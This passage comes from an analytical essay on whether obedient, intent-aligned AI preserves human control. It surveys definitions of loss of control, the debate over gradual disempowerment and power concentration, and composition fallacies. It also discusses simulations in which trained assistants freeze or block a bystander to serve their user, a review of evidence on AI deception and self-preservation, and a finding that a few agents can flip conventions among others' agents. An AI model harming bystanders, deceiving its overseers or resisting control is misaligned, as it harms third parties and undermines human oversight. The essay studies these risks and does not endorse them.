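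Other official wordings are even narrower about who must have control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The humans who normally direct a model are its developer and users. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the definition used by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, explicitly concerns a "human operator" who can no longer prevent undesired outcomes or return a system to a safe state.

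Public appeals for human control use similar terms. In 2025, experts from universities, AI companies and independent organisations signed a consensus statement at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which surveys definitions of loss of control, quotes the signatories as describing AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control", with catastrophic and existential risks. The survey found the definitions too varied to produce a common one, but those it quotes from the literature differ mainly in how severe the loss must be and whether people can reverse it. They do not specify how many people must share control.

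Researchers who collect evidence on loss of control need a definition that experiments can test. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer their system. They examined 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. They left out passive loss of control and the handing over of decisions. Under their definition, a system that robustly pursues its developers' goals is always under control, so their verdict does not cover what happens when many such systems act at once.

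Besides domination, Bales describes *incapacitation*, in which people lose the power to get food and shelter and build good lives, and *disenfranchisement*, in which humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement would rule out influence through democratic consultation and through "the dictatorial whims of a single human", so in this sense humanity keeps its influence as long as one person has it.

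Bales does not suggest that a dictatorship is as good as a democracy. He notes in a footnote that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society is different from a loss of democratic human control. He also recognises that a small group could use AI to disempower everybody else, and that widespread AI could make the world too complex for humans to shape. He sets both possibilities aside to study takeover by AI systems, but obedient systems could bring about either.

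Two of the papers use terms that do cover such cases. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that decisions once made by millions of people may in effect pass to a few companies and models. They call this *collective disempowerment*, whether it concentrates power in small groups or moves it away from humans entirely. Chin and colleagues understand control at the largest scale as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future.

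The rule of the thirty shows how much the choice of definition matters:

| Source | Who must keep control, and of what | Does rule by thirty people with obedient AIs count as a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* and *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Anyone, of AI systems | No |
| Shanghai statement | Anyone, of AI systems | No |
| Uuk and colleagues | Developers, of their own system | No, if the thirty are the developers |
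| Bales, on disenfranchisement | Any humans, of civilisation's shape | No |
| Clatterbuck and colleagues | People at large, of decisions that many once made | Yes |
| Chin and colleagues | Humanity, of its goals and future | Yes |

### Davidson's claim about concentrated power

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks that if alignment succeeded, gradual disempowerment would lead to something like the rule of the thirty. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper that he calls very rough, he argues that the convincing versions of their story either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans. He grants that all humans could lose power even if engineers had solved alignment, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

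He first argues that if AI does all the work, people stop earning wages, but those who own companies, land and computers still receive the income from them. Competition need not change that, because an owner who wants to keep up with rivals can tell her AI systems to make as much money as possible without consulting her, and the money is still hers. If the systems somehow earned wages themselves, those wages might fall to the cost of running the systems, because people could quickly build more computers to do the same work. If they didn't fall that far, humans could tax them at more than 50%.

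Davidson applies similar reasoning to culture and the state. AI systems may produce most of what people read and watch, but humans with money would still choose what to consume. Governments may stop caring about citizens whose labour they no longer need, but the people who run the governments would keep their positions. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies could lose power to systems that obey them. These people are few enough to reach an agreement, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, each would have a reason to keep it.

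He considers the concentration of power a serious risk, and adds that elites need not plan it. They could let markets and competition run while everyone else lost influence.

Kulveit replied in the comments that people who keep formal power may still lose real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from organisations that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a large say in the charges and could spend the proceeds. Officials still collect in the king's name, but the king no longer decides what they collect or how the government uses it. A wealthy owner whose AI systems manage everything could end up in a similar position. Kulveit also rejected the idea that a few dozen people control a state or large corporation. In his view, the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them.

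Kulveit also disagreed with Davidson about culture. Davidson treats what people want as given and asks who can pay for it, whereas Kulveit thinks culture largely determines what people want. For example, he said that anonymous accounts run by people with very little money influence what Elon Musk, the richest man in the world, thinks.

Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave up their remaining power partly because they knew what had happened to others. On this account, the history of monarchy resembles a violent AI takeover more than a gradual loss of power. The commenter accepted that writers had sincerely convinced some rulers to give up power, which is closer to Kulveit's story, but thought the threat of revolution mattered more.

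### How much of the dispute is about words

Part of this disagreement is about which reading matters. If "humanity stays in control" means collective control, Davidson accepts much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since he agrees that most people could lose their influence even with aligned AI. He denies that every human would lose it. Someone who cites his argument to show that aligned AI keeps humanity in control has therefore switched the meaning from collective control to human rule.

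The readings also differ on an outcome that Davidson describes when he tries to make the strongest case against his own position. A minority of careful people, advised by truthful AI, know how to use the resources of space well, but the decision goes to a vote and they lose. He counts this as a disaster because nearly everything of value goes to waste. But if the vote was fair and its result would have been carried out whichever side won, people together controlled the outcome, even though they made a bad decision, like the voters who put off repairing the pipes.

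His defence of handing decisions over to aligned AI also involves both welfare and control. He considers humans selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent compared with what such systems could be, and compares human control of big decisions to letting a ten-year-old make them. He wants the decisions to be good for humans, or to be what humans would have wanted. People would keep collective control after the handover if the systems changed course when people changed their minds. If the systems instead acted on their own idea of what was good for people and ignored objections, people might be better off, but they would not be in control.

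The rest of the dispute is factual, so no definition will settle it. It concerns whether owners and officials would keep real power over what their systems do, how strongly competition would push them to give it up, and whether a few dozen rivals could agree to stop. In his reply, Kulveit also asks whom the AI systems inside an institution obey, which bears directly on the premises. If a government's systems obey the president personally, a republic becomes something like a personal dictatorship, which he expects both officials and citizens to resist. If they obey the state as an institution, he expects the humans in office to end up approving whatever the systems propose.

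In the second case, each system would do what its principal wanted, but the principal would be an organisation. The premise that every capable AI has a *human* principal would then be false for some of the most powerful systems in the world, and obedience would not ensure even that humans rule. Davidson asked in response why the officials would not foresee this and adjust the systems' goals while they still could.

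## What each person can do and what all can do at once

The savings example concerned what happens when every household follows the same plan. People make a closely related error about what they can do when they assume that because each person could succeed, everyone could succeed together.

Suppose five people apply for one job, and the employer would be happy with any of them. Each of the five could get the job, but they could not all get it. Logicians write the two claims like this:

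- ∀x ◇Fx: for every applicant *x*, it is possible that *x* gets the job.
- ◇∀x Fx: it is possible that every applicant gets the job.

The symbol ∀x means "for every *x*", ◇ means "it is possible that", and F stands for getting the job. The two formulas differ only in the order of ∀x and ◇. ∀x ◇Fx is true if Ana gets the job in some possible outcome, Ben gets it in some possible outcome, and so on for all five. ◇∀x Fx is true if all five get the job in the same possible outcome. If all five could get it together, each of them could get it, so ◇∀x Fx implies ∀x ◇Fx, but the reverse inference is invalid.

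If the five were taking a driving test instead, the same invalid inference would lead to a true conclusion, because one candidate's pass doesn't prevent another's. The bridging premise in such cases is that all the successes are compatible, and checking them a few at a time may not establish this. A lift that holds four people can carry any four of five friends, but not all five.

Arguments about AI and control can take this form too. With an obedient and capable AI, any one person might be able to get the outcome they want. It doesn't follow that everyone could get the outcome they want if they all had such an AI.

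### Acting on an assumption that cannot hold for everyone

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, analysed the fallacy in these terms in *Logic and Society* (1978). When people act on the fallacy, each relies on an assumption about the others that could be true for any one of them but not for all of them at once, and their combined actions defeat their purpose. Elster called this *counterfinality*.

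In a lecture hall, someone who stands up gets a better view if the people in front stay seated. If the whole audience stands up, they see about as well as before and now have to stand. Similarly, each of the households that tried to save more assumed its income would stay at 100 a week. That would have been reasonable if only one household were saving more, but it was false when they all did.

*Elster, Marx and Methodology* (1989), a critical essay on Elster's work, points out that counterfinality strictly requires people to end up worse off, not just fail to gain, so the example depends on the listeners' tired legs. The essay adds that the people in the front row need some reason to stand, such as seats too low for the podium. It argues that the need for such details suggests the real problem lies in the messiness of the world and not in logic.

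Elster distinguished counterfinality from *suboptimality*, in which people correctly foresee what the others will do, respond as well as they can, and still reach a result they all like less than another they could have reached together. He thought the two often look the same from outside. He also called both of them social contradictions. The essay's author objected that it is hard to find any contradiction in what people do if one sets aside what they are thinking.

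The distinction still matters in practice, because better information helps in only some of these cases. Suppose every driver turns onto a quiet lane to avoid a traffic jam, each assuming that few others will. If they had known how many were coming, some would have stayed on the main road. But listeners who know that everyone in front is about to stand will still have to stand to see anything. An AI adviser that predicted crowd behaviour would help the drivers more than the listeners.

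### Cohen's locked room

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the best-known example of this gap between what each person can do and what all can do at once in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Ten people are in a locked room with one key. Any of them can use the key to leave, but the door then closes for good and traps the other nine. Cohen supposed that nobody tries to leave. Each person is free to go, since nobody would stop them, but only as long as the others stay. He concluded that the ten are individually free to leave but collectively unfree.

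Cohen meant the room as a model of workers who own no property and have to sell their labour. He thought most of them were free to leave their class, for example by opening a shop, but that the class as a whole was not, because there would not be enough openings for everyone. Some critics denied that even individual workers were free to leave. In *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985), Cohen replied to the philosopher George Brenkert that there were more routes out of the working class than workers trying to take them.

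In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, Andreas Schmidt raises a different objection. He agrees that something is wrong in the room, but doesn't think the group is unfree in any way beyond the unfreedom of its members. He argues that freedom is valuable because it is valuable to individuals, so a society's freedom should depend only on how free each person in it is. If groups also counted, someone would have to decide which ones, and everybody belongs to countless groups, such as the people who share their surname.

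Schmidt then has to explain why Cohen's room is worse than one in which all ten can leave one after another. If being free to leave just means that nobody is stopping you, each prisoner is equally free in both rooms. He answers that each of Cohen's prisoners is also dominated, since any of the other nine could take away nearly all their freedom by walking out. The prisoners have no good defence against this power. Leaving first would trap the others, and once someone has left, those who remain can neither undo it nor punish whoever left.

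Schmidt rejects the simpler view that people are free to do something only if everyone could do it at the same time, citing a counterexample from the philosopher John Gray. A telephone network can't carry calls from all its subscribers at once, but nobody thinks this makes the subscribers unfree. One caller barely reduces the other subscribers' ability to call, whereas one departing prisoner removes almost all of the other prisoners' ability to leave.

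Cohen and Schmidt disagree about who is unfree, but they agree about what the ten people can do. On either account, the fact that each person can leave doesn't mean that all can.

The failure of that inference also does not show that the ten lack collective control. If they can talk, they could draw lots to decide who leaves, or agree that nobody will, and the outcome would change with their decision. They would control who gets out, even though no decision could get all of them out.

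### Advantages that disappear when everyone has them

Some benefits of a personal AI resemble the key in Cohen's room. Suppose a landlord advertises ten flats, a hundred people want one, and the landlord picks whoever replies first. A tenant whose assistant replies within a second is almost certain to get a flat if everyone else is typing by hand. If all hundred tenants have the same assistant, ten still get flats and each tenant's chance is back to one in ten, even though every assistant has done exactly what its user wanted.

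A place in a queue is a *relative* advantage, because moving one person up means moving someone else down. Influence is often relative too. If a councillor has time to read only twenty letters a week, an assistant that writes persuasive letters helps the first few residents who use it but cannot help thousands at once.

Losing a relative advantage isn't necessarily bad, as Zuckerberg's example of the superintelligent lawyer showed. But people end up worse off when they have paid for an advantage they don't get, as the tenants would if each had to subscribe to an assistant just to keep the same one-in-ten chance. That would be a case of counterfinality. One tenant would find it hard to stop paying, because someone typing by hand against 99 fast assistants would have almost no chance.

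The example also assumes that all the assistants are equally good. If richer users had better ones, as Kulveit expects, the advantage wouldn't cancel out, and the flats would go to whoever had paid the most for speed.

Other gains can be shared by everyone. If an assistant explains a doctor's letter in the patient's own language, she understands her treatment better, and the help is just as useful to her if every other patient has it too. An assistant that finds a mistake in a tax return or teaches someone to read music also takes nothing from anyone else.

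Many uses of AI combine gains at another person's expense with gains that both people can share. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 500 for a second-hand piano and the seller would accept as little as 300, so a sale creates a benefit of 200 for them to divide. A buyer with a skilful AI negotiator might get the price down from 400 to 350, which costs the seller 50. If both sides have equally good negotiators, the price may well return to about 400. But the negotiators might also notice that the seller can deliver the piano for 20 and that delivery is worth 60 to the buyer. That adds 40 to the benefit, so both people can be better off.

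A technology could help everyone find better bargains, but it could not improve everyone's bargaining position against everyone else. Meta's promise to empower as many people as possible is credible for help with doctors' letters, but Meta can't keep it for places in a queue, because moving one person ahead puts others behind.

### What an assistant can cost a bystander

People who don't have an assistant may lose something when someone else gets one. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied this in simulations in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025, revised 2026), where they call the people affected *bystanders*. They give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. The assistant can do this without intending to or knowing it.

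To measure what a bystander loses, they used *empowerment*, which the researchers Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the mutual information between a person's actions and the situation they are in some steps later. Mutual information is a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, often in units called bits. For a person who starts in situation *s* and takes three actions, it is written

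I(A₀, A₁, A₂; S₃ | S₀ = s)

where A₀, A₁ and A₂ are the actions and S₃ is the situation after them. Klyubin and colleagues used the highest value that any way of choosing actions could achieve. Yang and colleagues used the value for the way that the person actually chooses.

In the simplest case, someone on a grid chooses at random between moving up, down, left and right. If each move takes her to a different square, her action determines which of four equally likely squares she reaches, and her empowerment over one step is 2 bits. If boxes block two directions, she stays where she is half the time, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. It is about 0.8 bits if boxes block three directions, and zero if they block all four.

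If a machine moved a person to a random square on a grid every turn, whatever she did, she might visit every square, but her empowerment would be zero. A measure that only counted the squares she could end up in would not capture this.

Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over the simulation, giving slightly less weight to later steps. They repeat this with a *reference* assistant in the same place, with the same people. The assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander's total is lower with it than with the reference assistant.

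They also prove a sufficient condition for this. Some of an assistant's actions are *tradeoffs*, which give the user more empowerment, counting later effects, and the bystander less than the reference assistant would. Suppose the assistant chooses tradeoffs more often than the reference assistant does, and each extra tradeoff reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least a certain amount. If these losses add up to more than the bystander gains from other differences between the two assistants, the assistant disempowers the bystander. For example, if five extra tradeoffs each take at least 0.3 bits from the bystander, who gains at most 1 bit in other ways, the net loss is at least 0.5 bits.

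The theorem comes close to assuming its own conclusion, that losses exceed gains. But it does identify what matters, which is how often an assistant takes opportunities to help its user at someone else's expense. Yang and colleagues ran experiments to measure how common this is, since the theorem can't establish that.

### Four hundred small worlds

In the experiments, a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal square, score a point on arrival, and then get a new goal. The assistant learns by trial and error over more than a million steps, and is rewarded only for how things go for the user.

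Yang and colleagues gave the assistant one of two objectives. In *empowerment maximisation*, it tries to increase the user's empowerment without knowing where the user wants to go. In *goal inference*, it helps the user reach their goal. They also gave the assistant one of four levels of ability, and randomly generated 100 layouts for each level. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, with standard errors.

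| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% ± 5.0 | 49% ± 5.0 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% ± 5.0 | 61% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box on the grid, without occupying a square itself | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps at a time | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 |

The objective made no significant difference to how often the two weaker assistants, which could move only adjacent boxes, disempowered the bystander. It made a large difference for the other two, even though the layouts were the same for both objectives. The most capable assistant disempowered the bystander most often of the four under goal inference and least often under empowerment maximisation.

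Yang and colleagues think this is because the two objectives treat the bystander's movements differently. An assistant helping the user reach a particular square treats a bystander who wanders into the way as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. In the simulations they looked at closely, this assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. The empowerment-maximising assistant estimates what the user could do next assuming that the bystander will move at random. Since the estimate already allows for the bystander's movements, the assistant has less reason to stop them.

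This explanation is a hypothesis. If it is right, the bystander did better with the empowerment-maximising assistant because of a detail in how the assistant predicted the user's future, and the lower rate doesn't mean that this assistant was more considerate. Neither objective gave any weight to the bystander's empowerment.

The weaker assistants got in the way in more ordinary ways. One that could only push boxes moved to the bystander's goal and stood on it for the rest of the simulation. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and stayed in it until the user came that way. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and an assistant that could have moved the box to free the bystander didn't, because doing so never helped the user.

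Yang and colleagues compared each trained assistant with one that acted at random, which could bias the disempowerment rates in either direction. A random assistant will sometimes move the box out of the trapped bystander's way by accident, so an assistant that leaves the bystander alone can count as disempowering them, even though they would have been just as stuck with no assistant at all. This could make the rates too high. They could also be too low for assistants that can freeze the bystander, since a random assistant with that ability would presumably use it now and then, and even a fairly intrusive trained assistant might compare well with it. The rates also don't show how much empowerment the bystanders lost, because even a small loss counts under the definition.

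The empowerment estimate is also simplified. The program tries each possible first move many times, has everybody, including the assistant, act at random for the rest of the three steps, and records where the person ends up. The estimate therefore reflects how the assistant has arranged the grid, but not what the trained assistant would do next. An assistant that stood aside until the bystander approached a gap and then blocked the gap might look better than it should.

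The program that generated the random layouts put the user in a spot with few exits and placed boxes next to it, so the user needed help from the start. These layouts are good for studying tradeoffs, but they aren't typical rooms, so they can't show how often a household robot or office assistant would disempower someone.

### Counting the bystander as well

Yang and colleagues also tried a *joint* objective, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on a separate set of 110 layouts in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts (96%), compared with 27% to 56% in the main experiment. This suggests that the rate depends heavily on the layout as well as on the objective.

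In 52% of the 106 layouts, the bystander had more empowerment under the joint objective than with the assistant that served only the user. In the other 48%, the difference was not significant. Bystanders reached their goals more often, partly at the expense of users, who reached theirs significantly less often. An assistant with the joint objective might be less intent-aligned with its user, and either the user would have to agree to the sacrifice or someone else would have to impose it.

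The joint objective gave both people equal weight, which is easy to justify when there are only two and nothing else is known about them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to choose the weights, and that with many bystanders the assistant would have to know what each of them was able to do. A scheduling assistant might manage this for a team of eight, but it would be much harder for an assistant that trades shares or bids for flats, because it affects people it never encounters.

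The two simulated people also followed fixed rules, so they couldn't respond to what happened to them. The bystander had none of the defences that Schmidt looks for when he asks whether someone is dominated, such as the ability to prevent, stop or penalise interference. A real colleague who could never get a meeting room would complain to the manager, who might tell the assistant to book fewer. Yang and colleagues say that bystanders who adapt are an important next step. They also put only one assistant on each grid. If the bystander had one too, it might free the trapped bystander from the corner, or the two assistants might keep moving the same boxes back and forth.

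## How a system gets properties its parts lack

Yang and colleagues studied a single assistant, but when many agents act in the same place, their combined result can have properties that none of them has. These are called *emergent properties*, and they arise from how the parts interact. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it drives forwards.

### Emergence without mystery

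The word "emergence" sounds mysterious partly because some philosophers use it for a much stronger claim, that a whole can have powers its parts do not fix even in principle. On this view, someone who knew everything about the parts and their arrangement would still have something to learn about the whole. Some have said this about consciousness. Critics of the composition inference need only the weaker claim that obedient agents, acting on one another, can produce a result their principals did not choose.

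In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the American philosopher Mark Bedau defined a more modest kind of emergence. A property is weakly emergent if the parts, the rules they follow and the outside conditions fix it completely, but it can be derived only by working through the interactions step by step, as a simulation does. His examples came from the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is either on or off. A square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. The rules are simple, but one starting pattern of five squares keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and the way to find that number is to run the pattern.

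Some failures of the composition inference are easy to predict, as with the five friends and the lift that holds four. Weak emergence makes failures harder to foresee. A regulator who read every instruction people gave their AI systems might still have to simulate the combined result or wait to see it.

### Mild preferences and a divided street

The best-known example comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he asked whether people with fairly mild preferences about their neighbours could end up living in separate districts. He moved two kinds of symbols by hand along rows and around squared boards. A smaller version on a circular street shows how the process works.

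Sixteen households live around a circle, eight from group A and eight from group B. Each is content if at least two of its four nearest neighbours, two on either side, belong to its own group, so an evenly mixed neighbourhood satisfies it. A discontented A household and a discontented B household can trade houses. Both gain, because a house with too many B neighbours for an A household suits a B household, and vice versa.

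At first the groups alternate, and everyone has exactly two neighbours of each kind and is content. Then the households at numbers 2 and 3 swap for a reason unrelated to their neighbours, perhaps because one wants a bigger garden. The table shows one sequence of trades that could follow.

| Stage | Houses 1 to 16 | Discontented households | Average share of neighbours from own group |
|---|---|---|---|
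| At first | ABAB ABAB ABAB ABAB | none | 50% |
| After 2 and 3 swap | AABB ABAB ABAB ABAB | 2, 3, 5, 16 | 44% |
| After 5 and 16 trade | AABB BBAB ABAB ABAA | 7, 14 | 56% |
| After 7 and 14 trade | AABB BBBB ABAB AAAA | 9, 12 | 69% |
| After 9 and 12 trade | AABB BBBB BBAA AAAA | none | 81% |

Each trade makes two households content but leaves another two outnumbered, until the street consists of two solid blocks. No household wanted this separation, and everyone would have been just as content in the alternating street, so the preferences alone don't explain it. The outcome also depends on the order of events. Right after the first swap, four trades are possible. If 2 and 3 trade back, the street returns to its original pattern, but each of the other three leads to complete separation.

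Larger versions of Schelling's model behave similarly. In the one that comes with NetLogo, a program for building simulations, simulated people who want at least 30% of their neighbours to be like them end up with about 70% on average. The model shows that mild preferences can be enough to separate two groups, but it doesn't show that they were the main cause of segregation in any real city, where laws and lenders often kept groups apart deliberately.

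If every household had an AI agent that looked for houses and arranged trades, each agent could do exactly what its household asked and the street would still divide. Whether the residents had lost control would depend on what else they could do. If they all preferred a mixed street but could act only by trading houses one pair at a time, their shared preference would have no effect. A residents' association with the power to veto trades could keep the street mixed with the same households and agents, so control depends on how the parts are arranged, as in the earlier example of a market with or without an exchange.

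### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, and that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Some accidents happen because a component breaks, but others result from how the components interact, even when each one works as its designers specified.

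In one of her examples, a computer at a chemical plant controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into a reactor. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave everything else as it was. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, and the computer followed this rule. But it had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low flow. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

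The computer did what its programmers had specified, and testing it more thoroughly against that specification would not have prevented the accident. Leveson proposes treating safety as a problem of control. Engineers have to decide what the whole plant must never do, such as heat up without enough cooling, and make sure that someone or something has the information and the power to prevent it.

Her example doesn't transfer directly to intent-aligned AI. The computer followed a rule literally, but an AI that understood the reaction and was trying to do what the plant's managers wanted would have kept increasing the water. The plant also had a single owner who wanted one thing, so better understanding could have solved the problem. When agents serve principals who want different things, an agent may understand the whole system and still have no reason to protect it.

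### The crash of 6 May 2010

In one well-documented case involving many principals, American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points, its biggest drop within a trading day up to that time, and CNNMoney (2010) reported that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value.

The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated for nearly five months. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), centres on a sale by one fund manager, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. The firm owned a lot of shares and decided to protect itself against a fall in prices by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini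 is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so the seller gains when the index falls.

The firm gave the job to a program. According to the report, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program was meant to sell 9% of the volume that the market had traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The firm had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual orders and programs that took price and time into account. This time the sale took about twenty minutes.

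The staff reconstructed the sequence as follows, in New York time:

- *2:32 p.m.* The program starts selling. Worries about Greek government debt have already pushed share prices down that day, and fewer people than usual are offering to buy.
- *2:32 to 2:41.* Among the first buyers are high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They end up holding about 3,300 contracts more than they have sold.
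- *2:41 to 2:44.* These firms sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their risk. They trade nearly 140,000 in all, over a third of the market's volume, and the price falls by about 3%.
- *2:45.* Few other buyers remain, and the high-frequency traders pass contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they trade more than 27,000 contracts, but their purchases exceed their sales by only about 200.
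- *2:45:28.* A safeguard at the exchange automatically stops trading in E-Minis for five seconds. When trading resumes, the price steadies and then rises.

The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) pointed out a feedback loop in this sequence. The program sold in proportion to volume, which is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in an ordinary minute, and the program sells 900. If they then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600 in the next minute, even though no new buyers have arrived. Meanwhile, other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market, where some shares traded for a penny.

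### The dispute over the cause

*Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the futures trade publication FOW, said the report by the two commissions' staffs named the fund's sale as the main trigger. The commissions stated on the report's title page that they had expressed no view on its analysis or conclusions.

CME Group (2010), which runs the E-Mini market, disputed the emphasis the next day. It pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded on the day of the fall. The fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising again. Waddell & Reed made the same point in its own defence. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", because buyers were disappearing before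 the sale began.

People also disagreed about the role of high-frequency traders. *The Flash Crash*, a study based on trading records, concluded that these firms, 16 of them in the E-Mini market, did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the days before. In 2015 the authorities arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London. He had placed large sell orders he meant to cancel, to make other traders think the price was about to fall. The CFTC said this had contributed to the crash, and Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest* reported that the exchange was willing to look at any new information.

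CME Group's figures are consistent with the staff's account, because a sale that makes up only 5% of a market's volume could still start a fall that other traders' reactions continue. Measuring the sale's effect would require knowing what would have happened without it, which is difficult in a market where every program responds to the others.

For the composition inference, whether the programs did what their owners wanted matters more than how much blame each deserves. The fund's program followed its instruction, but the fund presumably didn't want to sell into a collapsing market. An intent-aligned agent might have slowed down or asked. That part of the crash resembles the chemical reactor. The high-frequency traders' programs are a better example because their owners did want to hold as few contracts as possible when prices were falling, and smarter software would not have removed that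 motive. Sarao's software also did what he wanted, which was to mislead other people.

The crash therefore supports the claim that programs can serve their owners and together produce something that hardly any owner wanted. It gives much less support to the fear of a lasting loss of control. The exchange had the power to halt trading, and a five-second halt was enough to let buyers return to the futures market. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to do so much work, so quickly, that people will be unable to supervise it closely. The market in 2010 also moved too fast for close supervision, but people had agreed in advance on the rule that triggered the halt.

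### A classification of failures among many agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by several dozen researchers led by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three ways a group of AI agents can fail. *Miscoordination* happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together, such as two delivery robots that keep blocking each other in a corridor. *Conflict* happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate although cooperation would be better, as in an arms race. *Collusion* happens when agents cooperate but people need them to compete.

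Hammond and his co-authors also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely:

- Some agents know things that others don't.
- Agents form networks, in which a small change can spread widely.
- Competition selects for agents with undesirable traits.
- Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops, as in the 2010 crash.
- Agents cannot make promises that others have reason to trust.
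- A group develops goals or abilities that its members lack.
- Having many connected agents gives attackers new opportunities.

These categories don't distinguish obedient agents from disobedient ones. An agent can get into a conflict because it is loyal to its principal or because it ignores its principal, and only conflicts that arise from loyalty bear on the composition inference. Computer scientists have also proved that perfectly obedient agents can produce poor results for their principals. Experiments with language models, the systems behind chatbots, give some idea of what groups of agents do in practice, but the experiments differ a good deal in how far the agents were obeying anyone.

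### Groups that develop a shared bias

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether groups of language models would develop conventions without a leader. Each group had 24 agents, all copies of the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with four models. At each step the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they differed. An agent could see only its own last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group.

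The groups agreed on a single letter anyway, usually within about 15 rounds, and so did groups of 200. Some letters won much more often than others, even though all were equally good, and the favourites depended on the model. This happened even with two models that showed no preference among the ten letters in their first choices.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with only two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, agents running on the model Llama-3.1-70B picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. But the agents responded unevenly to experience. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third encounter, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time, and the groups then tended to settle on it.

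The bias is thus weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. It follows entirely from how single agents respond to their memories, but the usual test, asking a fresh agent for its preference, does not detect it. Testing one agent across many possible histories would have revealed the unevenness in its responses, but predicting which letter a group would adopt would still require working through the agents' encounters.

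Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg, two social scientists, objected that the models might recognise a well-known game from their training data and act out its usual ending. They also thought agreement was trivial once agents tended to repeat whatever had worked. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models, when asked, responded as if they were playing against one partner. If each pair had stuck to its first success, the group would have split between many letters and never agreed. The reply is stronger on the bias than on the agreement, because knowing that such games end in agreement would not lead a model to prefer M to Q.

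In a further experiment, some agents always played a different letter from the one the group had settled on. The share of such agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. At the low end, one agent was enough in a group of 48. Someone who controlled a few agents might therefore change the convention in a group of other people's agents, even if every agent was serving its own principal.

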